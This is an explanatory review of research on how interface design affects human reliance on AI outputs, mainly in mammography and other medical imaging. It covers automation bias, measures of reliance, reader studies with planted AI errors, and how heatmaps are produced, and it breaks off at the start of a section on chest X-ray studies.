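# Interface design and human reliance on AI outputs in public services and clinical imaging

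## What does it mean to rely on an AI output, and how much reliance is right?

In medicine and public administration, AI systems increasingly advise on decisions that a person still has to make. The output might be a mark on an image or a recommended action. Reliance is the person's observable behaviour in response to that output. An accurate system improves decisions only to the extent that people follow it when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. The way a screen presents the output can affect how often they do each.

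A radiologist opens a screening mammogram on which software has already circled a cluster of white specks in the left breast. The right breast is unmarked. She has to decide whether to call the woman back for further tests, and her decision covers both breasts. In a benefits office, a caseworker opens a claim and sees a panel that reads "Recommended action: request proof of address", with a button to accept. He can accept the recommendation, pick another action from a menu, or read the file first.

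Other outputs include a plain label, a probability, or a category on a standard scale such as BI-RADS, which radiologists use to rate suspicion on breast images. A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most influenced the result. Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, draft letters and answer questions. One screen often combines several forms. For example, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking display with a verdict, a certainty score, an explanation and two evidence documents. A missing mark is also an output, because the radiologist will take it to mean that the software found nothing there.

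### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whereas reliance concerns whether people act on that party's advice. The two often diverge. A caseworker may distrust a recommendation but accept it because the queue is long. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may also trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

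A survey in which staff report trusting an AI tool is weak evidence of how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores correlated moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Four outcomes

If the AI output is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or overrides it, there are four possible outcomes.

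| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is following a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance requires both following right outputs and overriding wrong ones. Many legal rules demand human oversight, in which a person can understand, check and override an output. This oversight assumes that the person has some ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

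Real decisions are a little more complicated than the table suggests. When there are more than two options, a person can reject wrong advice and still choose badly, so Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, count rejecting wrong advice as a recovery only if the person also finds the correct answer. People also often have an alternative to accepting or rejecting the advice. Warren and colleagues, for example, let participants choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

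Over-reliance also covers two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following a wrong prompt, as when the radiologist recalls a healthy woman because of the circle, or the caseworker demands a document that the claimant has already sent. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not prompt for it, as when the radiologist passes over a tumour in the unmarked breast. Where software only marks suspicious findings, commission errors produce false positives (reporting a finding that isn't there) and omission errors produce false negatives (missing a real finding).

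### A worked example

Suppose a person working alone gets 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, an AI gets 90 right, and their errors are independent, so that a case one gets wrong is no harder than usual for the other. Then both are right in 76.5 cases (0.85 × 0.90 × 100), only the AI in 13.5, only the person in 8.5, and neither in 1.5. If the person keeps any answer the AI shares, the AI's advice can change the person's answer only in the 22 cases where they disagree.

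Let *a* be the share of right advice that the person accepts in disagreements, and *b* the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The number of cases the team gets right is

76.5 + 13.5*a* + 8.5(1 − *b*).

A person who accepts nearly everything, with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.9, brings the team to about 90.2, hardly better than the AI alone. A more selective person, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, brings it to about 91.6. The selective person loses more cases by rejecting right advice (2.7 against 0.7) but saves more by rejecting wrong advice (4.25 against 0.85). Accepting all the right advice and rejecting all the wrong advice (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) would give 98.5.

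If a new display simply makes people more willing to go along with the AI, *a* and *b* rise together. If they are equal, the formula reduces to 85 + 5*a*. Moving from no acceptance to complete acceptance then gains at most five cases in 100, because it replaces the person's error rate with the AI's. To do better, a design has to separate *a* from *b*.

The ceiling of 98.5 depends on the AI's and the person's errors being independent. If the AI's ten errors all fell among the person's fifteen, the person would never be right when the AI was wrong, and the team could not score above 90 with any display.

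In an experiment on used-car prices, *a* and *b* rose together. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether asking prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, each with an explanation. The richer display raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode went from 43.8% to 35.4%. These shares cover all cases, because participants did not give their own answer before seeing the advice. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the AI's own 75%.

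The gain came from the mix of cases. Because the AI was right three times in four, following right advice one percentage point more often adds three times as much to overall accuracy as overriding wrong advice one point more often. The results were almost exactly what a uniform increase in agreement would have produced. Mishra and colleagues could not statistically confirm the fall in overriding across all four of their displays, though they found one when they isolated the effect of the separate verdicts. They found no sign that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

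People can get better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, however. Cohen and colleagues gave participants logic questions with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. When an LLM's explanation was added to the bare answer, participants agreed with 89.2% of the right answers instead of 62.5%, and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones instead of 27.5%. Their accuracy reached 72.5%, higher than the AI's own, though each group had only 20 people. On visual puzzles, participants given LLM explanations agreed with 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones, so the improvement on logic questions may depend as much on the task as on the display.

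### How real teams compare

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They found gains when the person was better than the AI and losses when the AI was better, as in the worked example. Their follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered 420 papers and found that human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human audits, and only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects compare the combination with the better of the two. Still, the pattern matches the 2024 results in an almost entirely new set of studies.

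People who use an accurate system do not automatically become as accurate as the system. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows why the usual definitions of reliance give contradictory answers about whether people in such studies rely too little or too much. The worked example has the same problem. Suppose a person accepts 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The team gets 89.35 cases right, which is more than the person would alone but fewer than the 90 they would get by always following the AI, so the person seems to under-rely. But the team loses 5.1 cases by accepting wrong advice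 and only 4.05 by rejecting right advice, which suggests over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating how much a person relies on the AI from how well the person chooses when to rely on it. They define the level of reliance as the probability of taking the AI's answer when the person and the AI disagree. In this example, the person takes it in 14.55 of the 22 disagreements. Someone who took the AI's answer equally often, but chose perfectly when to do so, would accept all 13.5 right answers and 1.05 wrong ones, and would get 97.45 cases right. The person actually falls 9.15 cases short of the ceiling of 98.5. The level of reliance accounts for 1.05 of those cases and poor discernment for the other 8.1. This calculation assumes that the case material allows a perfect choice. Often it will not, and then the fair benchmark is the best a rational person could do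 with the information on the screen.

Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition treats all errors alike. Accepting wrong advice is a lesser fault when the person's own judgement was no more likely to be right than when there was strong evidence against the advice. The labels in the four-outcome table describe how a decision turned out, so they do not prove that the person was unreasonable.

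### What the measures count

Experiments measure reliance in several ways, which give very different results for the same people. The table shows the common measures for three people from the worked example.

| Measure | What it counts | Accepts nearly everything (*a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.9) | Selective (*a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5) | Perfect discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final decisions | 90.2% | 91.6% | 98.5% |
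| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI | 98.5% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| Switch fraction | Disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer | 93.1% | 68.4% | 61.4% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice, where the person began wrong | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | Refusals of wrong advice, where the person began right | 10% | 50% | 100% |

Agreement is highest for the least discerning of the three. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out that cases without an initial disagreement are not clear evidence of reliance, and these make up 78 of the 100 cases here. The switch fraction excludes them but still counts good and bad switches together. Only the last two measures, which correspond to *a* and 1 − *b*, separate good switches from bad ones. These two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style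 on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

Both measures need a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies collected one, but there is no such record when a mammogram opens with the AI's marks showing. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, so they provide limited evidence about radiologists or caseworkers.

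Overall agreement with the AI misleads most when the condition is rare. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled about 2% of the women. If six of 1,000 women have cancer and an AI wrongly clears two of the six, a reader who always follows the AI agrees with it 100% of the time and misses both cancers, while a reader who overrides it only on those two women agrees 99.8% of the time and misses none. Accuracy has the same weakness, since software that cleared every woman would be right in 99.4% of cases.

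Because most people screened don't have the disease, screening studies report sensitivity, the share of real cases correctly called positive, separately from specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly called negative. The rarity of disease also makes it hard for readers to notice omission errors, where they miss a case the AI failed to flag, because an AI's "nothing found" is almost always right. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automated advice is reportedly most persuasive when it indicates that a case is normal.

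### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

This pull is called automation bias, a term from aviation research. Flight computers had taken over much of the work of monitoring an aircraft, and psychologists asked whether crews were still watching. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for the omission and commission errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking and thinking carefully. Automation bias is related to anchoring, the pull of a value or suggestion a person has already seen.

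*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a test in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but the instruments never would.

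Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. They still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, because the aid helped on the many events where it worked. An aid can therefore improve performance overall even when it leads to automation bias, and an average score can conceal that bias.

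Professional pilots made such errors too. In a flight simulation, Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect, but that pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The second finding came from an analysis after the fact, so it may reflect the kind of pilot who feels accountable as much as the feeling itself.

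Medical researchers took up the idea as decision support spread through hospitals. Early experiments found omission errors in computer-aided reading of mammograms. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, then measured both kinds of error in one task. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients, each with one dangerous item on the list of medicines. Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous item in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the dangerous item and warned against a safe one, the students missed the dangerous item in 77.8% of scenarios and left out the safe one in 64.3%.

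The students could open a standard drug reference from the same screen and had instructions to check every alert against it. Longer cases and interruptions made no significant difference to the errors. One explanation is that the students didn't look things up, but Lyell and colleagues also cite studies in which people viewed all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

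## What happens to readers of medical images when the AI is wrong?

The correct reading of a mammogram is often known only later, from a biopsy or years of follow-up, so researchers who study the effect of AI errors use old cases whose outcomes they already know. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of these images under different conditions, usually with and without the AI output. A random sample of patients would contain few AI errors, so researchers often include many cases that the AI gets wrong.

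### Cancers without a mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the generation of mammography software before today's AI, marked features that might be cancer so that readers would not overlook them. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 film readers 60 sets of mammograms with the CAD output. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen them so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. To clarify unexpected findings, they then asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without CAD. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, 21% of the readers with CAD indicated cancer, compared with 46% of those without it.

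Some of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups of people, since nobody read under both conditions. However, later experiments found the same pattern, which *The message matters* calls an over-reliance effect. Correct prompts reduce misses, but when the software fails to highlight a cancer or highlights the wrong area, readers miss more cancers than they would without the software.

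Average results can hide how CAD affects different readers and cases. AuntMinnieEurope describes an evaluation in which a standard analysis found that CAD had no net impact on detection. When Alberdi's group reanalysed the data, they found both gains and losses, depending on how sensitive the reader was and how difficult the case was.

### Wrong categories from a simulated AI

A prompt marks a place on the image and leaves the reader to interpret it. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the screen also suggests a conclusion. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale while seeing a suggested category for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first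 ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Readers with moderate experience were right 81.3% of the time with a correct suggestion and 24.8% with a wrong one. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would hardly notice which readers were most vulnerable to the AI's errors.

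Both figures in each pair come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, so the fall of about 60 points among inexperienced readers is the difference between their results with correct and incorrect suggestions. It does not measure how much worse they did with incorrect suggestions than they would have done with none, because correct suggestions may have raised the 79.7% figure.

Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, so their tendency to follow it may have little to do with AI.

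### Where readers look when the AI misses a cancer

The most detailed evidence on missed cancers comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases again, this time with commercial software from Lunit. The software marked every region it scored 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100.

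The software itself had made the errors, which affected 28 of the 60 cases. It gave correct prompts for 26 of the 40 women with cancer and missed the other 14. It gave false prompts for 14 of the 20 healthy women and cleared the other six.

On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). The same people read the same images both times, so the drop cannot be due to differences between groups of readers, as it might have been in 2004.

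False prompts had the opposite effect. Among the 14 healthy women with false prompts, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. These images also looked suspicious to the readers, who cleared a median of only three of the 14 without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such woman. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding in her mammogram without AI. Only two did with the AI, which displayed three prompts with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Because the scores rate how suspicious each region is, the low ones may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled her.

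The eye-tracking data suggest that readers searched a little less when the AI was wrong. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On images of healthy women with false prompts, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Correct AI output did not change how readers fixated. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses, and describes the review of false prompts as quicker and more superficial.

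These changes of 4% to 6% are small given that sensitivity fell by almost half. An average over the whole image could hide a larger change in one region, so readers may have missed the tumour because they skipped the area containing it. They may also have looked at the tumour and dismissed it, as in the "looking but not seeing" effect. The fixation averages cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

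Another eye-tracking study, by Jesse Gommers and colleagues, supports the first. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that AI support made radiologists more accurate and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that they also looked at less of the breast overall. Concentrating on the marked area helps when the cancer is inside it, but leaves less attention for a cancer elsewhere. This pattern may not hold for other displays. In the chest X-ray pilot that *Eye tracking as a tool* reports, readers reached the lesion sooner with the software but spent longer on the image, and their gaze changed differently from that of Gommers' readers.

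### What a missing mark tells the reader

The earlier screening example, with cancer in six of every 1,000 women, shows how much it should reassure a reader when the AI does not flag a woman's images. Suppose the AI flags 69% of cancers and wrongly flags 4% of healthy women, as a commercial system did in a Swedish experiment described below. It will flag about four women with cancer and 39 without, so only about one flag in ten is right. Of the 957 women it does not flag, about two have cancer, so a woman without a flag has a risk of about two in 1,000 instead of six in 1,000.

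A reader who works with such a system sees false flags every day, so they have many chances to learn to dismiss them. A missing flag is wrong only about once in 500 women, and the reader may not hear of the mistake until the cancer appears months or years later. Readers therefore learn to doubt a flag much more easily than they learn to doubt the absence of one.

In the test set that Taib and colleagues used, 14 of the 20 cases with a negative AI result (70%) were cancers. In screening, it is reasonable to treat a negative result as reassuring, because that would be correct for about 998 of 1,000 unflagged women. The size of the drop in sensitivity therefore partly reflects the unusually high share of cancers among the test set's negative results.

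Among the unflagged women in the clinic, a human reader can add only the two cancers that the AI missed. If readers search less carefully because nothing is marked, they are more likely to miss those two as well.

Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, noted the same asymmetry in an editorial that Hall quotes. Experienced radiologists used good judgement on the false prompts but were prone to automation bias when the AI missed a cancer. She warned that readers who are used to an AI that performs well might also overlook a change in its performance after a software update. But long habit is unlikely to explain these results, because the readers had little experience with AI. They seem to have been influenced by the absence of marks almost from the start.

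Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should set thresholds to minimise missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false prompts. They also want the number of prompts not to rise, because cases with more prompts take longer to read. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Changing the threshold alone cannot achieve both aims, because a lower threshold marks more healthy tissue as well as more cancers. Reducing misses without adding prompts requires a more accurate algorithm.

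### Experience and false marks

A study of brain scans found that false AI marks strongly affected beginners. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, in 20 scans. Three were residents with at most a year of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three board-certified neuroradiologists. In ten of the scans, commercial software had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. The other ten contained only correct marks.

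Every radiologist read each scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans came with AI in the first session and half in the second, so practice or fatigue could not systematically favour one condition. The researchers first showed the radiologists five correct AI findings to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

The residents working alone were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of places the software had wrongly marked, but in only seven of 30 when they could see the marks. The number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended for these findings rose from nine to 21. The board-certified radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 18 ratings without the marks and 14 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The neuroradiologists were certain in 19 ratings both with and without the marks.

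The residents also gained the most from the AI. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the fall was not statistically significant. The more experienced groups already found nearly every aneurysm without the AI. A department that withheld the AI from residents to protect them from false marks would therefore also miss the aneurysms that residents find only with its help.

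False marks matter because aneurysms are uncommon. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have one, and that an AI detects 91.2% of these and correctly clears 83.5% of the other patients. About 16% of all results would then be false alarms and only one AI finding in ten would be real. (The paper gives 11.3%, or one in nine, but that figure is the ratio of true to false alarms.)

Experienced readers could still have reasons to follow the AI's marks. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a positive AI finding even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. If the radiologist's doubt is correct, the patient still has an unnecessary scan.

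Many readers were also unconcerned about aneurysms that the software might miss, because they assumed the vendor had optimised it for high sensitivity. Kim and colleagues did not test missed aneurysms, so their study shows only that the neuroradiologists stayed steady when the AI made false marks. The experienced breast readers in the NHS study also handled false marks well, but they missed many of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

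### A change in the threshold for recall

With AI, the NHS readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancers it had missed and fewer of the healthy women it had wrongly flagged. Readers who became more reluctant to recall anyone would produce both changes.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, measured this kind of shift using 758 screening mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two of three breast radiologists assessed each mammogram, and a discussion settled any case that either had flagged. The radiologists read the whole set without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software. The software's threshold for flagging a woman matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

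| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Even without AI, the study radiologists recalled far more women than the original screeners had. Nobody had told the radiologists how many of the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common it was in the set and unconsciously lowered their threshold for recall. The comparison is imperfect because the original screeners were different people and knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies.

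Adding the AI moved the radiologists back towards the AI's balance of sensitivity and specificity. They missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124. In the individual readings, 168 assessments changed from positive to negative, 57 of them for women who had cancer, and six changed from negative to positive.

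Nearly all the reversals involved findings that the radiologists had rated in the middle of their five-point suspicion scale, and they rarely abandoned one they had rated highly suspicious. They reversed themselves more often on subtle signs, such as a distortion of the tissue or a difference in density between the breasts, than on calcium specks. The radiologists therefore weighed the AI's output against what they saw, and it influenced them most when they were undecided about the image.

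Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, the reader's threshold shifts towards the AI's, so one type of error becomes rarer and the other more common. In the second, wrong AI output leads readers to make more mistakes of any type. They suggest that programmes could use the shift in thresholds deliberately, for example to make different readers recall women at similar rates, whereas extra mistakes have no such use.

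The NHS results look like a shift in the readers' threshold for recall. But a general reluctance to recall should have changed their eye movements on all cases, and these changed only where the AI was wrong. Both studies also always put the reading without AI first. If readers recall fewer women the second time they see a set, with or without AI, some of the change would have happened anyway. A group that read the set twice without AI would have shown whether this was so.

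### Why readers change their minds

Readers may change a rating because the AI output shows them something they overlooked, or because they trust it more than their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten Romanian radiology residents which of these had happened. The residents had three to 12 months of experience in breast imaging. They rated 223 breasts without AI, and four weeks later they reviewed their ratings with the AI output in view.

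Residents changed 216 of the 2,230 ratings. In 79 cases they said the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and in 70 they said they had trusted the AI over their first judgement. The other 67 changes had other or unclear reasons. Two expert radiologists had also rated every breast. Of the changes, 131 brought the resident closer to the experts' rating and 80 took the resident further from it.

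The residents' confidence changed more often than their ratings did. In 325 cases a resident kept the rating but became more or less confident in it, and in 271 of these the resident gave trust in the AI as the reason. Across all the ratings, confidence rose 372 times and fell 57 times, but exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents trusted the AI even though it analysed only flat mammograms, while they also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers.

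The residents also responded to missing marks, lowering 67 ratings and raising 12 when the AI reported no findings. When it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered three. Cîrlig and colleagues planted no errors, so these figures describe how residents use AI output in general. The study also had no comparison group that reviewed its own ratings without AI. Residents had to explain their changes by choosing from three ready-made reasons, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

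Without AI, the residents chose exactly the same BI-RADS category as the experts less than half the time, but they came within one category in 88.6% of ratings. This also matters for interpreting the Dratsch results, because an experiment that counts only exact matches can record many errors that would make little difference to the patient.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of 7%, though performance improved overall. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The effect is smaller than the one Dratsch found, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the 7% excludes cases where the expert was wrong from the start and Dratsch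 had no first judgement to compare.

### How far the numbers carry

The table sets out how the experiments exposed readers to AI errors.

| Study | Readers | Cases | Wrong AI output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 20 and 19 | 60 | Half of the 30 cancers | Two separate groups |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 50 | 12 of the last 40 cases, simulated | Right against wrong suggestions |
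| Taib and colleagues | 10 | 60 | 28 cases | Without AI, then with it |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | 20 | 10 cases | With and without AI, order balanced |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | 3 | 758 | 133 cases | Without AI, then with it |
| Cîrlig and colleagues | 10 | 112 | No planted errors | Without AI, then with it |

In the screening example above, the AI was wrong for about 41 of 1,000 women, or 4%. In the sets built around AI errors, it was wrong for 30% to 50% of cases (or of cancers, in the 2004 study). If the inexperienced readers in Dratsch's experiment had faced wrong suggestions 4% of the time instead of 30%, and had responded the same way, their overall accuracy would have been about 77% instead of 62%.

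Cancer was unrealistically common in Taib's set, but the rate at which the AI missed it was more realistic. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. At Karolinska, software from the same company failed to flag 118 of 379, or 31%, though at a threshold of 40 instead of 10.

A reader study with enough missed cancers can estimate how much sensitivity falls when the AI misses one. It cannot say whether an AI finds more cancers on balance, because that depends on how often it misses them. Let *s* be the share of cancers that the AI marks, *g* the rise in readers' sensitivity on those cancers, and *l* the fall in their sensitivity on the rest. The overall change in sensitivity is

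*sg* − (1 − *s*)*l*.

Suppose *l* is 32 percentage points, the fall in the NHS study. If the AI marks 65% of cancers, as in that test set, readers must detect about 17 points more of the marked cancers to find as many cancers overall as they would without AI. If it marks 90%, a gain of less than four points is enough. AI-supported reading can therefore find more cancers overall, as it did in large screening trials, even if readers become much worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses.

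Correcting the results for the true frequency of cancer doesn't fully solve the problem, because readers behave differently when cancer is common. At Karolinska, the original screeners wrongly recalled only six of the 379 healthy women, or about 16 in 994. With AI, specificity rose by 19 points, which would mean about 186 fewer false recalls among 994 healthy women in ordinary screening, far more than the original screeners made.

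The loss on missed cancers could be larger or smaller in clinics than in tests. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets become rarer, and puts the prevalence of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%. Readers in a clinic also see the AI fail less often, which gives them less reason to doubt it. On the other hand, their mistakes can harm patients, unlike mistakes in a test, and they usually have earlier images for comparison.

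Results from a few readers can be uncertain even when the number of readings is large. Kim and colleagues based their sample size on 360 readings, but these came from nine people, three in each experience group. In the Romanian study, residents raised 125 ratings and lowered 91. The imbalance would be statistically significant in a simple test that treats these 216 changes as independent. Once Cîrlig and colleagues allowed for the same ten people having rated the same breasts, the share of changes that were increases could plausibly lie anywhere between 40% and 74%, so it is unclear whether the AI made residents more suspicious or less.

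## Do marks, heatmaps and explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes?

When an AI gives only a label or score, the reader can check it only against the image. Developers therefore often add an explanation, such as a box around the suspicious region, a saliency heatmap or a line of text. They hope that people who can see what an output depends on will notice when it depends on the wrong thing.

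*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviews 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with unexplained AI output. In the five that found an improvement, clinicians may only have agreed with the AI more often, as people did in the used-car experiment, and not caught more of its errors.

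### How software produces a box and a heatmap

A region box usually comes from a detection model trained on images in which experts have outlined the findings. For a new image, the model outputs many candidate rectangles, each with a score. The software removes duplicates and draws the rectangles that score above a threshold, or no box if none do. A reader can look inside a box and judge whether anything is there.

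Other models give one score for the whole image, and a heatmap is an attempt to trace that score back to places in the image. A common method is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small pattern detectors:

1. The network processes the image. One of its last layers produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.
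2. The software takes the score it wants to explain, for example the score for "suspicious", and calculates how much it would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients over each map, which gives the map a single weight. A positive weight means that more of the pattern would raise the score.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets any negative total to zero.
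5. It enlarges the result to the size of the image and colours it, often from blue for low values to red for high ones.

The heat in a cell is max(0, *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …), where each *A* is a map's value in that cell and each *w* is the map's weight. Suppose only two maps matter, one for star-shaped densities with a weight of 0.8 and one for smooth fat with a weight of −0.3. A cell with values of 5 and 1 gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.7 and turns red. A cell with values of 0 and 4 gets −1.2, which becomes zero, so the cell stays blue.

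Real feature maps aren't labelled with names like "star-shaped densities", and a heatmap adds them together, so users can't tell which pattern caused an area to be highlighted. A red patch over the heart on a chest X-ray could reflect an enlarged heart, a pacemaker or lettering on the film.

Cohen and colleagues made the heatmaps for their visual puzzles by a more direct method called occlusion. Their software blacked out a square of 20 by 20 pixels, recorded how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed, then moved the square ten pixels and repeated this across the image. It recorded the size of each change but not its direction, so a region that counted against the answer looks the same as one that counted for it. It also rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1. The most influential region is therefore bright red even if hiding it hardly changed the score.

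Both methods show which parts of the image influenced the output, but not what the model detected there or why that is evidence for the answer. Readers have to supply those reasons themselves, and a radiologist who sees red over a dense patch may assume that the software responded to the same features they would.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. At each reading, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

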